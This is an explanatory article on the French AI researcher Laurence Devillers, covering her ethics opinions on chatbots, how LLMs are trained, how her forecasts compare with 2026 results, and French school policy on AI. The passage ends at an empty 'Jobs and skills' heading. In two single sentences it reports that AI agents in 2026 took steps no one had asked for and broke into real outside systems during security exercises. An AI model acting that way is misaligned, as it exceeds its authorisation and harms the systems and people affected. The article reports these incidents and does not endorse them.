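# Laurence Devillers on ChatGPT and the Generative AI Boom

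## Who is Laurence Devillers, and why is she asked about ChatGPT?

Laurence Devillers, born in Burgundy in 1962, is a French computer scientist. She is a professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University in Paris and a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and she studies how people and machines converse, in particular how software can detect emotion in a voice. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, she has also commented in public on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large collections of data. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. (Sonia Devillers, the journalist at the radio station France Inter, is a different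 person.)

### From speech recognition to emotion

A postgraduate course on phonetics and on reading spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a voice, decided Devillers's career, according to *Laurence Devillers*, an undated profile by her employer, Sorbonne Université. Jean-Sylvain Liénard, who taught the course, became her thesis director. She defended her thesis in 1992. It was about recognizing continuous speech with a system that combined a neural network with a Markov model, according to *Laurence Devillers*, an entry on the French AI news site ActuIA.

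A Markov model treats an utterance as a chain of hidden states. Each state has some probability of producing a given sound and some probability of leading to the next state, and the program looks for the chain most likely to have produced the recording. The model learns the typical shape of each sound. Devillers's system combined it with a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connections are adjusted during training. The network learned how the sounds differ, and the combination gave more precise recognition than the older method. Even on the processors of the time, she could improve it further by running several networks in parallel, each from a different random starting point.

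Devillers was working with neural networks and sequence probabilities thirty years before ChatGPT. In the profile she says these machines recognised speech "without any linguistic knowledge" and that, however close their performance came to a human's, the results were "meaningless for the machine". Both ethics opinions she later helped write make the same point about language models.

Devillers worked on a system for learning French at the Paris branch of the Stanford Research Institute before becoming an associate professor at Paris-Saclay in 1995. There she built spoken dialogue systems, notably for the SNCF, the national railway. In 2000 she began modelling emotion in the voice, and in 2006 she earned her habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, on the perception, detection and generation of emotions between humans and machines. In 2012, after a year in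 the Sorbonne's sociology department, she joined the laboratory that is now LISN, the Interdisciplinary Laboratory for Digital Sciences, to lead a team studying the emotional and social side of spoken interaction.

At LISN she also heads the HUMA-AI-NE chair, which studies emotional interaction between people and machines and its ethics. She has more than 200 publications, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Laurence Devillers*. LISN's *Devillers Laurence* also lists her as president of the Blaise Pascal Foundation, which promotes mathematics and computer science to the public.

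Devillers turned to ethics in 2016, after fifteen years of teaching computers to recognise feelings, when she began to ask what companies' systems do with the emotions they detect. She told her university that such devices can greatly help people who are depressed or losing their independence. But she had also come to see "the strong manipulative power of these objects", which call their owners by their first names and claim to love them.

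### Two official opinions on chatbots

Much of her standing in the French debate on chatbots rests on two public documents. In December 2019, on the Prime Minister's initiative, France set up the National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN in French) under the national bioethics committee. The Prime Minister had asked for advice on medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and conversational agents, the committee's term for chatbots. As co-rapporteurs, Devillers and the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum led the drafting of the advice on chatbots, which became CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021).

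The working group ran a long public questionnaire between June and October 2020. It discussed the roughly 100 replies in three sessions and chose not to analyse them quantitatively. The members present at the plenary voted unanimously for the text on 15 September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT was released, and the committee published it on 9 November with a press release, CNPEN's *Agents conversationnels* (2021).

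At the time, most chatbots followed scripts written by their developers. The opinion nonetheless discusses at length the newer kind, built on language models, and describes GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT's model was developed. Its main concern is the user. People project human traits onto anything that addresses them in natural language, a habit researchers call the ELIZA effect after a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating users' own phrases back to them. CNPEN held that this projection is spontaneous and often unconscious, that marketing makes it worse, and that a model's sentences are "devoid of lived experience". In its earlier questionnaire, CNPEN had given an example of what might result, saying that a chatbot with no representation of the world could well produce a phrase such as "black milk".

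When Devillers presented the opinion to the medical press, she stressed users' interests. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Chatbots en santé* quotes her as wanting users always to have a choice and the ability to understand and "change certain parameters" (translated from French).

The second commission came from Jean-Noël Barrot, then minister for digital affairs, on 20 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. The committee adopted CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) on 30 June and announced it on 5 July in CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023). This time the co-rapporteurs were Devillers, Grinbaum and the roboticist Raja Chatila. The opinion has ten recommendations on design and twelve on governance. Among other things, it asks developers to have testers attack their models before release, to publish the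 results, and to mark machine-written text so that readers can distinguish it from human writing. It also asks the European Union to treat generative AI systems as high-risk under the AI Act, which the Union was then negotiating and adopted in 2024. The Union did not go that far and instead gave general-purpose models a separate set of duties.

That last request seems slightly at odds with her Sorbonne Université profile, where she says she wants to lay foundations for good practice, not to regulate. The two are easier to reconcile because the opinion is not hers alone. A plenary of more than two dozen people, including lawyers and economists, adopted it, and nobody outside the working group can tell which sentences are hers. She did help lead the drafting both times, according to the documents.

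### Public interventions since ChatGPT

In early 2023, Devillers was an obvious person for a French university or newsroom to ask about ChatGPT. Universities were uneasy about the program. Sciences Po had asked its teachers on 26 January to forbid students from using it unsupervised, and a cheating case had come up at Strasbourg on 3 February. Sorbonne Université's *Impromptu ChatGPT* (2023), a set of slides for staff from that February, describes these events and lists Devillers among the university's own experts on the subject. She also had radio experience, having discussed talking machines with the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron on the France Inter programme *Grand bien vous faire* in early February 2021. ActuIA pointed its readers to the recording.

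Devillers's fullest statement of the period is her book *L'IA, ange ou démon ?* ("AI, angel or demon?"), which the Paris house Cerf published on 13 March 2025. Its thesis, according to the publisher's description, is that AI is a metaphysical revolution as well as a technological upheaval. In this account, chatbots will become people's imaginary friends and guardian angels and will know everything about their private lives. They will change how people believe, create, pass on knowledge and love, "for better and for worse" (translated from French). The publisher also promises that the book will strip AI of its magic, although the description opens with the return of invisible powers. Some of this is marketing, and Dominicans founded Cerf, but the imagery predates the book. CNPEN wrote in 2021 that visions of a "virtual friend" and a "guardian angel" were driving chatbot research.

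In November 2025, after a conference in Marseille, Devillers spoke to an industrial magazine for DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025). Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. On 4 December 2026, the French Senate's television channel broadcast a conversation that Jourdin (2026), in *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs*, introduced with her warning that without safeguards "we are heading for major risks" (translated from French). A person can hold both views, even though the headlines, which editors choose, seem to conflict. The 2023 opinion expressed both, calling general AI an "unattainable but still fascinating horizon" whose promoters avoid the concrete problems.

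The table lists her main dated interventions since late 2022 and the form in which each one reached the public.

| Date | Intervention | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | Opinion on generative AI, as co-rapporteur (CNPEN) | Text, in French and English |
| 2023–2024 | *Who Hacked Garoutzia?*, a play written with Serge Abiteboul and Gilles Dowek, in Avignon and then Paris (Polytechnique Insights) | Stage |
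| 13 March 2025 | *L'IA, ange ou démon ?* (Devillers) | Book, 288 pages |
| 20 May 2025 | Talks and panels at Paris-Saclay SPRING (ActuIA) | Live event |
| 18 November 2025 | Interview after the AIM conference in Marseille (DirectIndustry) | Text, in English |
| 2026 | *Living with AI*, published by Denoël (Polytechnique Insights) | Book |
| 4 December 2026 | Interview in the series *Longue Vue* on Public Sénat (Jourdin) | Video, with a short written summary |

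### How a chatbot like ChatGPT produces an answer

Her criticisms of ChatGPT are mostly about a procedure that has two stages. The first stage uses only text.

Software cuts an enormous collection of documents into tokens, short strings of characters that may be words or parts of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. A neural network called a transformer then adjusts the weight of each token in a passage according to the others, a mechanism called attention. The network learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Nobody has to label anything, because the document already contains the right answer.

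CNPEN's account of all this is clear but contains two errors. CNPEN writes that a transformer learns regularities between tokens without being influenced by their order. Attention alone does ignore order, which is why designers add information about each token's position. Without it, the network would have little to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The opinion also gives 512 as the length of the vectors in GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That was the length in the original transformer of 2017, and GPT-3 already used 12,288.

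Take the words "The capital of Australia is", and suppose that only three tokens could follow. The network gives each a score s, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(s / T) / (sum of exp(s / T) over all the tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness the program allows. With invented scores, the result looks like this:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
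|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

In training, T is 1 and the penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token in the document. If the document has "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If it has "Melbourne", the penalty is about 2.41. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's coefficients to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. Truth affects training only through what people wrote, so if enough documents had "Sydney" in that place, "Sydney" would get the top score.

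To answer a question, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. At a temperature of 1, about a third of the draws in the example name the wrong city in an equally grammatical sentence. This is the simplest form of hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source. At a temperature of 0.5, the share falls to about 13 per cent. Lowering the temperature does not help, however, when the wrong token has the highest score. CNPEN recommended that designers let users adjust this setting themselves, which is similar to what Devillers had told the medical press.

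A network at this stage continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The second stage turns it into a chatbot. Laure Soulier, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, explains the steps in Sorbonne Université's *ChatGPT*. Pairs of people first write conversations, with one playing the machine, and engineers train the model on these. The model then generates several answers to the same conversation, and human annotators rank them. The engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to estimate how well people would rate an answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher estimates.

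In the Australian example, annotators who know the capital would raise the probability of "Canberra", but others might prefer a confident paragraph about Sydney. The reward model would learn that preference just as readily. As Soulier says, this kind of reinforcement learning does not force the model to produce truthful information. The first ChatGPT also could not look anything up on the web. Developers have since linked their chatbots to search engines and other tools, and now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Both changes give the model a source of correction that the 2022 version lacked, although a typical chatbot still writes its answer one token at a time.

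## What does she say ChatGPT cannot do, and has that held up?

In the winter of 2022–23, Devillers gave one of her earliest explanations of ChatGPT, for ten-year-old readers of the French children's daily *Mon Quotidien*. The paper asked her why the program made it easier for pupils to cheat. In Playbac Presse's *Pourquoi le site Internet ChatGPT facilite-t-il la triche des élèves*, she replied that ChatGPT is impressive at grammar and spelling but "sometimes gives false or absurd answers" (translated from French) because it cannot reason. She added that it was very easy to trick and could produce both accurate and misleading content. She expected ChatGPT and similar software to improve, and thought this would be interesting to watch.

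By the spring of 2023, other commentators were citing her on a second fault, ChatGPT's missing sources. *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023), published on 14 April by the French anti-abortion association Alliance Vita, refers to an interview she gave France Inter. The article describes ChatGPT as unreliable and its sources as "neither referenced nor authenticated". It credits Devillers directly after the point about sources, so the description of ChatGPT as unreliable may be the association's own. After Italy blocked ChatGPT at the end of March, the essayist Gaspard Koenig credited researchers like her with the subtler point that ChatGPT can list sources on request, but they are probable sources and not the exact ones.

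By November 2025 she had extended her criticism of ChatGPT into a forecast about LLMs in general. "With LLMs we're reaching saturation," she told DirectIndustry. She said that systems that process little besides text don't understand the world or have any sense of context, so they will stay reactive and unable to produce an action plan. She described talk of superintelligence as marketing by companies that had invested too heavily to turn back, and predicted that some people would look like charlatans when the LLM bubble burst.

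In the same interview, she called herself "very pro-technology" and said that LLMs can write, help people create things and serve industry if companies use them wisely. But she objected to putting them in everyone's hands while letting people believe false things about them.

### False answers and missing sources

The claim for children has held up well, partly because it was limited to "sometimes". In a clip that the parliamentary channel LCP published on 1 December 2026, the neuropsychologist Sylvie Chokron made a claim that is harder to defend, that an AI's answer has a strong chance of being false. Imperatrice (2026), in *Sur LCP, cette neuropsychologue nous explique qu'une réponse d'IA*, objected that hallucinations are real but that their frequency depends on the question, the model and the tools it can use.

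The differences between models are large. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm published the figure for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the other three in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column of the table is an illustration that assumes each model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly.

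| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions, if it knows 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% | 236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | 16 |

The 59% is the share of false answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all its answers. A model that knew 900 of the 1,000 answers and guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest would make 59 errors. One that knew only 500 and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest would make 55, but would leave far more questions unanswered. Still, the model with the highest rate of the four comes from the company that makes ChatGPT, so her warning about that product stands. Her explanation looks weaker, because if false answers simply followed from an inability to reason, Google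 could hardly have trained an LLM to decline to answer 96% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

She was right about the first ChatGPT's handling of sources. It had no documents to consult, so when a user asked for references, it generated them token by token, like the rest of its text. It could combine a plausible author, journal and year into a citation for an article that nobody had written. In a chatbot with a search engine, the software first fetches pages and adds their text to the conversation. The model can then link to real pages, though it may still misreport their contents.

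A link also does not authenticate a source, and this half of her complaint has held up longer than the other. In November 2025, when chatbots could already search, she cited research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, which had put 300 questions about Ukraine to several chatbots and found that some of their information came from Russian networks. Answers that draw on such sources can mislead even if every sentence has a reference.

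Koenig went further than she did. He argued that nobody can demonstrate, refute or explain what ChatGPT produces, because machine learning is a black box. But a reader who knows Koenig's date of birth can refute a wrong one without knowing how the program arrived at it. In 2026 mathematicians showed that people can also demonstrate an output without that knowledge.

### Reasoning and saturation

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A computer has checked each step of the proof, so its validity does not depend on how the agents reached it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI used a method from his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

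In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous* describes the argument that followed about how close machines now are to general intelligence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

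"It cannot reason" was a fair description of ChatGPT in early 2023, when it often failed at school arithmetic. It is wrong about LLM-based systems in late 2026, which can reach new results through long chains of valid steps, unless reasoning requires something more than that. Devillers told her young readers that the software would improve, but in November 2025 she mistakenly said it was close to its limit.

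The most direct test of saturation uses pretraining loss, a measure from the first stage of training. It is the average penalty a model receives for giving the right token a low probability in text it has not seen. If LLMs were saturating, this loss would level off as developers spent more on training.

OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), measured on internal code that the models had not seen in training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, the curves researchers use to relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

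METR's figure is for base models, before search engines, proof checkers or reinforcement learning are added. The part that predicts the next token is therefore itself improving, and faster than before. This makes it hard to defend her forecast by arguing that the LLM had stopped improving and that the systems of 2026 owe their success to those additions.

She next made a narrower claim, that LLMs "won't take us much further in representing humans", and a falling loss on OpenAI's code is poor evidence for or against it. But a moment later she said without qualification that they would not go very far, and a year of results has contradicted that.

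### Plans and actions

Her forecast that LLMs would be unable to produce an action plan was already doubtful when she made it. By November 2025 programmers were using coding agents, which are LLMs inside a program that can carry out commands. The model writes a list of steps and then a first command. The program runs the command and adds the output, often an error message, to the text. The model then uses this longer text to predict what to write next, which may be a correction, another command or a new list. Predicting one token at a time does not prevent planning here, because the plan becomes part of the text that every later prediction depends on.

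Such agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, an agent has to divide up the work, keep track of what it has done and change its approach when a test fails, which requires more than reacting to the last message.

Agents are still "reactive" in one respect, since they usually start when somebody gives them a task. Once started, they choose their own steps, and in 2026 several took steps that no one had asked for. This is relevant to the dangers Devillers takes seriously.

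She has a better case with physical action, where she claimed that these "disembodied" machines would be incapable of a plan of action. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is a high failure rate for household jobs, and a simulation is easier than a real kitchen, but 61 successes are too many for her claim to hold.

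Her description of LLMs as tools that process little besides text was also out of date. In November 2025, the leading chatbots already accepted images and sound as input.

### Superintelligence, marketing and the bubble

The success with the Riemann hypothesis prompted more talk of superintelligence. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, wrote on X about entering the singularity, a hypothetical period of runaway technological progress. Zoom Tech suggests judging such statements by how well a system performs, how many different skills it has and how autonomously it works. AI systems have now gone beyond what any human had managed in mathematics. But the humanoid test and the guessing rates show that their range of skills is still uneven, and superintelligence in the usual sense has not arrived.

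Devillers's claim was about motive, however, and is harder to check. The companies that talk most about superintelligence do have something to sell, and many people suspected them before she did. In 2023 Alliance Vita interpreted the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training large models as part of a publicity plan, and noted that Musk's foundation had supplied about 3.5 million of the organiser's 4 million euros in 2021. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent university AI researchers, also signed, and marketing is a weaker explanation for their signatures than for a company's press release. Koenig, who names both, thought their fears were exaggerated.

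Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, shares her low opinion of the word "superintelligence" but explains its popularity differently. He called it "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026) for the newspaper Libération. He attributed much of the talk to young Silicon Valley employees who have never built products for ordinary customers and who discuss such ideas among themselves, much as people did in Parisian cafés in the 1920s. If he is right, many people who talk about superintelligence believe what they say, and "marketing" would be the wrong word for it even if their employers profit.

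She gave no date for the bubble, so events cannot yet prove her wrong, but they have not proved her right either. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Fortune reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026), and by 4 December they stood about 45% above it. Such swings are compatible with a bubble. Even a crash would not confirm her technical claims, because investors can overpay for technology that works, as they did with railways in the 1840s.

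### JEPA, the alternative she favours

Devillers expects progress to come from a different kind of system, such as JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). Its main advocate is Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, who has held his position through the results of 2026. According to Zoom Tech, he still says that LLMs will not be enough for general intelligence, points to physical tasks that any child picks up naturally, and argues for world models. These are learned internal representations of how a situation changes, which a system can use to predict and plan. LeCun too has a stake in the argument, since he left Meta to found a company on this approach.

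Devillers told DirectIndustry that an LLM predicts the next word, whereas here "we'd want to predict the next action". The system would interpret what is happening from images, sound and context, extract abstract concepts, and chain them together to form actions.

The published systems work somewhat differently. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, a group at Meta that included LeCun, described one in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part x into vectors. A second network, the predictor P, receives those vectors and the positions m of the hidden patches, and has to predict the vectors that belong there. The penalty is the distance between prediction and target:

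loss = | P(E(x), m) − E′(y) |

Here y stands for the hidden patches, and E′ is a copy of the encoder that slowly follows the original. The copy is there because a single encoder that supplied both the input and the target could make the loss zero without learning anything, by giving every video the same vector.

Predicting vectors lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict. To fill in a hidden patch of a tree pixel by pixel, it would have to guess the position of every leaf. A vector can record that a tree is moving in the wind and leave out the rest.

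In a second stage, the researchers added actions by training a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements. The predictor takes the current scene and a proposed movement and predicts the vectors of the resulting scene. To plan, the system receives a photograph of the goal, tests many sequences of movements in the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It makes the first movement, observes the scene again, and repeats the search. In laboratories new to the system, and with pictures of the intermediate stages to guide it, it picked up and correctly placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%.

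Devillers is right about the abstraction and about learning from what a camera sees, but she has the prediction backwards. The system takes an action as input and predicts a representation of its consequences. It finds the action by search. The same researchers did test how well V-JEPA 2, with an extra classifier, could anticipate a person's next action in kitchen videos, and the right action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time. Her word "concepts" is also optimistic, because nothing in the training requires a vector to match an idea that a person would recognise.

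JEPA is less of a rival to the LLM than her contrast implies. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM, and the combined system could answer questions about videos. Robots may well need something of this kind. But the 2025 experiments with cups and boxes fall far short of showing that JEPA will overtake language models in general, and the results of 2026 have made that harder to show.

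### What "understanding" means

Researchers can test one part of her claim about understanding, that LLMs have "no world representation", and they began doing so before she made it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still work out which player held each square from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

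For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi routes. It gave good directions, but the street map they reconstructed from its output included streets that do not exist, and its performance fell when they forced detours on it. Language models can therefore have representations of a world, so "none" is too strong, but these are sometimes accurate and sometimes so inconsistent that they fail when conditions change.

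She also told DirectIndustry that a user may be in despair and the machine "won't understand that at all". This makes sense only if understanding a feeling takes lived experience, which a chatbot's sentences lack, according to the 2021 opinion she helped write. If understanding means picking up signs of despair, the claim is false, and her own career is evidence against it, since she has spent more than twenty years building software that detects emotion in voices.

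On that definition, no proof or benchmark score could count against her claim, but she also cannot use the claim to predict what the machines will fail to do. In the interview she went straight from "no understanding" to "so they won't go very far". The second does not follow from the first, because a system without any inner experience could still prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Tests without people

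Her criticism of benchmarks has held up best. In November 2025, she said that evaluators seldom test AI agents in interactive, real-world scenarios and rely on benchmarks that are "mostly well-known or tightly controlled", whereas human beings live among countless events in space and time. She said the Sorbonne and the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission, do evaluate models, but large companies do not take the time.

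Much of the evidence against her other claims is open to this objection. AA-Omniscience consists of questions with known answers, a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, and the humanoid test involves interaction, but with a simulator. None of them measures what happens when a frightened person talks to a chatbot every night for three months, which is the kind of case she has studied and worries about. Developers do have a reason to keep some tests tightly controlled, because in 2026 several companies' agents broke into real outside systems during security exercises.

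The nearest thing to current support for her view is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), in which researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training is probably part of the reason. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. There is no such check for whether a reply comforted someone or a piece of advice was wise, so developers have to rely on people's ratings.

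That is close to her point about human contexts, and it gives some plausibility to her narrower claim that LLMs will not get much further in representing humans. It does not support her broader claim. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

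## What does she say about schools and work?

Devillers objects to giving everyone LLMs without an explanation, but French pupils already have them. Oudeyer (2024) reported in *IA générative, société et éducation* that more than 80% of secondary pupils used generative AI, for school or otherwise. According to Les Cahiers pédagogiques' *Faire ses devoirs avec l'IA, ça s'apprend* (2026), nearly 80% of pupils used it for homework by June 2026, and some let it do the work for them.

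At the end of the November 2025 interview, DirectIndustry asked Devillers whether she was concerned about how the French authorities were handling all this. She answered that "there is a cosmic void in education" and that she could say so directly to President Macron or any minister.

### The "cosmic void" and her remedy

Devillers says France is "surviving on an elite" who grew up before generative AI existed, and she does not see how the next generation will understand ever more complex models without a strong education. She says teachers also need training, but not through MOOCs (massive open online courses) or the superficial "sprinkling" they get now.

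The remark about the elite proves less than she wants it to. The people who built ChatGPT also grew up before generative AI, and Devillers learned her trade on spectrograms and Markov models. An education in mathematics and language served them well when the technology changed. She may instead worry that pupils who have always had a machine to write and program for them will never learn to do either alone. Nobody schooled that way is old enough yet to run a laboratory, so the evidence will take years to arrive.

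Cnesco (2024), a French centre that studies the school system, evaluated AI4T, a European-funded course on AI for working teachers. *Intégrer des outils IA en classe*, Inria Learning Lab's summary of the project's lessons, recommends more contact with trainers and other teachers, which a video course lacks. That supports Devillers's remark on MOOCs, but the summary also recommends putting practice before theory. One teacher it quotes had heard about ChatGPT in training but had still not found a tool that everybody would allow in class.

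Devillers leans towards teaching theory. She wants dedicated courses on the new tools and the concepts behind them, including epistemology (the study of how people know things), ethics and a philosophy "very applied to what we're living through". She wants these courses to help young people avoid manipulation and choose freely before they are adults. She sees ethics, law and industrial standards as the three pillars of control over AI, and thinks schools should teach ethics "starting with the youngest students".

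### The Foundation's modules

The Blaise Pascal Foundation, which she chairs, has made short lessons of this kind. She told DirectIndustry that they explain harassment, the capture of attention, attachment, and what it means when "the computer does my homework". There are 11 lessons for pupils aged 8 to 12, according to the Foundation's *Digital Ethics Capsules for Children* (2025). Each has a video with a mascot called E-Bou, a glossary, suggested activities and a guide to help teachers new to the subject prepare quickly. A session lasts about an hour. The Foundation hopes to reach as many classes as possible, particularly in rural and disadvantaged areas, and lets anyone reuse the material for non-commercial purposes.

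Devillers complained that the Foundation was struggling to get the education ministry to adopt the modules, and called the ministry's slowness "anti-progress". Her complaint is not very strong. In late September 2025, eight weeks before the interview came out, the Foundation was still looking for teachers to try the modules and comment on them. It planned an introductory session for December. A ministry responsible for about 12 million pupils could reasonably wait for the results.

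The modules are also brief. Eleven hours is less than half of the 24-hour week in a French primary school, so a critic could call that sprinkling too. The modules may be a sensible start, but they are far from the dedicated courses she asks for.

### Cheating and homework

In the winter of 2022–23, when *Mon Quotidien* asked her about cheating, Devillers talked mainly about reliability. A pupil who handed in ChatGPT's work risked handing in its mistakes. This warning was useful at the time, but it weakens as the models improve, and it gives pupils no reason to do their own homework once the model's answers are correct.

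On 14 December 2023 she spoke online to pupils at three lycées, one in Bulgaria and two in France. According to the organisers' summary, she called for AI to be demystified and explained that a machine has no body, intentions or emotions and only copies knowledge and simulates feelings. This is a kind of critical thinking about what the machine is, but the summary includes no advice on homework or on how to check what the machine writes.

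By 2025 the Foundation was treating homework as an ethical issue, alongside attachment and harassment. This approach will stay useful longer, because a child can discuss what she loses when a computer writes her essay whether or not the essay contains errors.

Some teachers have dealt with the problem by changing what they mark. Télérama's *Chacun cherche son IA* (2025) describes a class in the Créteil school district, outside Paris, where pupils type their own text into a program called Écrivor, click on headings such as "following the instructions" or "level of language", and then revise what they wrote. Their teacher, Alix Callies, grades the revisions. She says no pupil now asks ChatGPT to write the text, because there would be no point. This is only one teacher's account, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require teaching pupils epistemology.

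### The ministry's answer

The ministry had done more by November 2025 than the word "void" implies. In *IA et éducation*, Jean presented the ministry's position as of January 2024. Teachers could use AI to prepare lessons and to run activities under their control, within data protection law. They also had to help pupils think critically about AI as part of citizenship education.

A fuller framework followed in June 2025. Académie de Bordeaux (2026), the regional education authority, reduces it to seven principles in a set of training slides:

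- authorised but strictly controlled use
- absolute protection of personal data
- respect for the values of the French Republic's schools
- transparency and human supervision
- economy and environmental responsibility
- critical thinking and digital culture
- training and support for staff

The ministry then made AI the theme of the new school year and encouraged secondary teachers to experiment, as Télérama reported that August. The ministry also introduced short AI courses for pupils of about 13 and 15 on Pix, a public online platform for digital skills.

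Internet Sans Crainte's *L'IA et ma citoyenneté numérique* (2025) is a teaching kit on AI and digital citizenship for pupils of about 8 to 12, the same ages as the Foundation's modules. A local education office in the Alps offers it on its website. According to the kit, UNESCO recommends a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI, so these children would learn about the tool before they are supposed to use it, which is the order Devillers wants.

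The two sides even agree that pupils should learn concepts. In a charter on Éduscol, the ministry's site for teachers, two ministry directors say it is essential that pupils truly master the concepts behind digital services.

Devillers and the ministry differ over where AI should be taught. The ministry adds it to existing subjects, chiefly media literacy and civics, along with short online courses. This lets it start immediately without taking hours from French or mathematics. Devillers wants separate courses. She objects that a history teacher with no training in AI will cover it thinly or not at all, and the ministry's plan does depend on such teachers.

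Other public bodies have taken positions closer to hers. In October 2024, a year before her interview, a report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, proposed including AI in teachers' initial and continuing training. It also proposed compulsory teaching on AI's technical, social and ethical aspects. *Sortir de la clandestinité*, by the Conseil de l’IA et du numérique, the state's advisory council on AI, makes eleven recommendations, including a national training programme for teachers, AI education from primary school and new forms of assessment. Another official report, on the government website Vie publique, has a section on teacher training whose heading calls for rethinking and strengthening that training.

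"Cosmic void" is an exaggeration, and unfair to the people who wrote the framework. But many official sources agree with her about teacher training. Advisers would hardly recommend setting up a national programme if a good one were already running.

### Does the teaching have to come with the tool?

Her complaint assumes that people need to be taught about chatbots before or while they use them. Researchers can test this, but comparing pupils who have a chatbot with pupils who don't would only measure the effect of the chatbot, not the added effect of lessons about it.

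In a proper test, every class would use the same chatbot, and half the classes, chosen at random, would also get the lessons about it. Teachers would have to mark both halves the same way, since a change in marking seems to have been enough to alter what pupils did in Callies's class. The test would also have to measure more than marks, because Devillers wants pupils who can resist manipulation, and a mathematics exam does not measure that. Researchers could show each pupil 20 answers from the chatbot, five of them false, and count the false ones the pupil accepts and the true ones the pupil rejects. If they counted only the false ones accepted, a pupil who distrusted everything would get a perfect score.

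Devillers cited no experiment of this kind in the interview. Her premise is plausible, and the ministry seems to share it, since its framework lists critical thinking and staff training alongside authorised use. A trial could also help resolve their disagreement by comparing classes that take a separate AI course with classes that learn about AI in civics or media lessons.

### Jobs and skills

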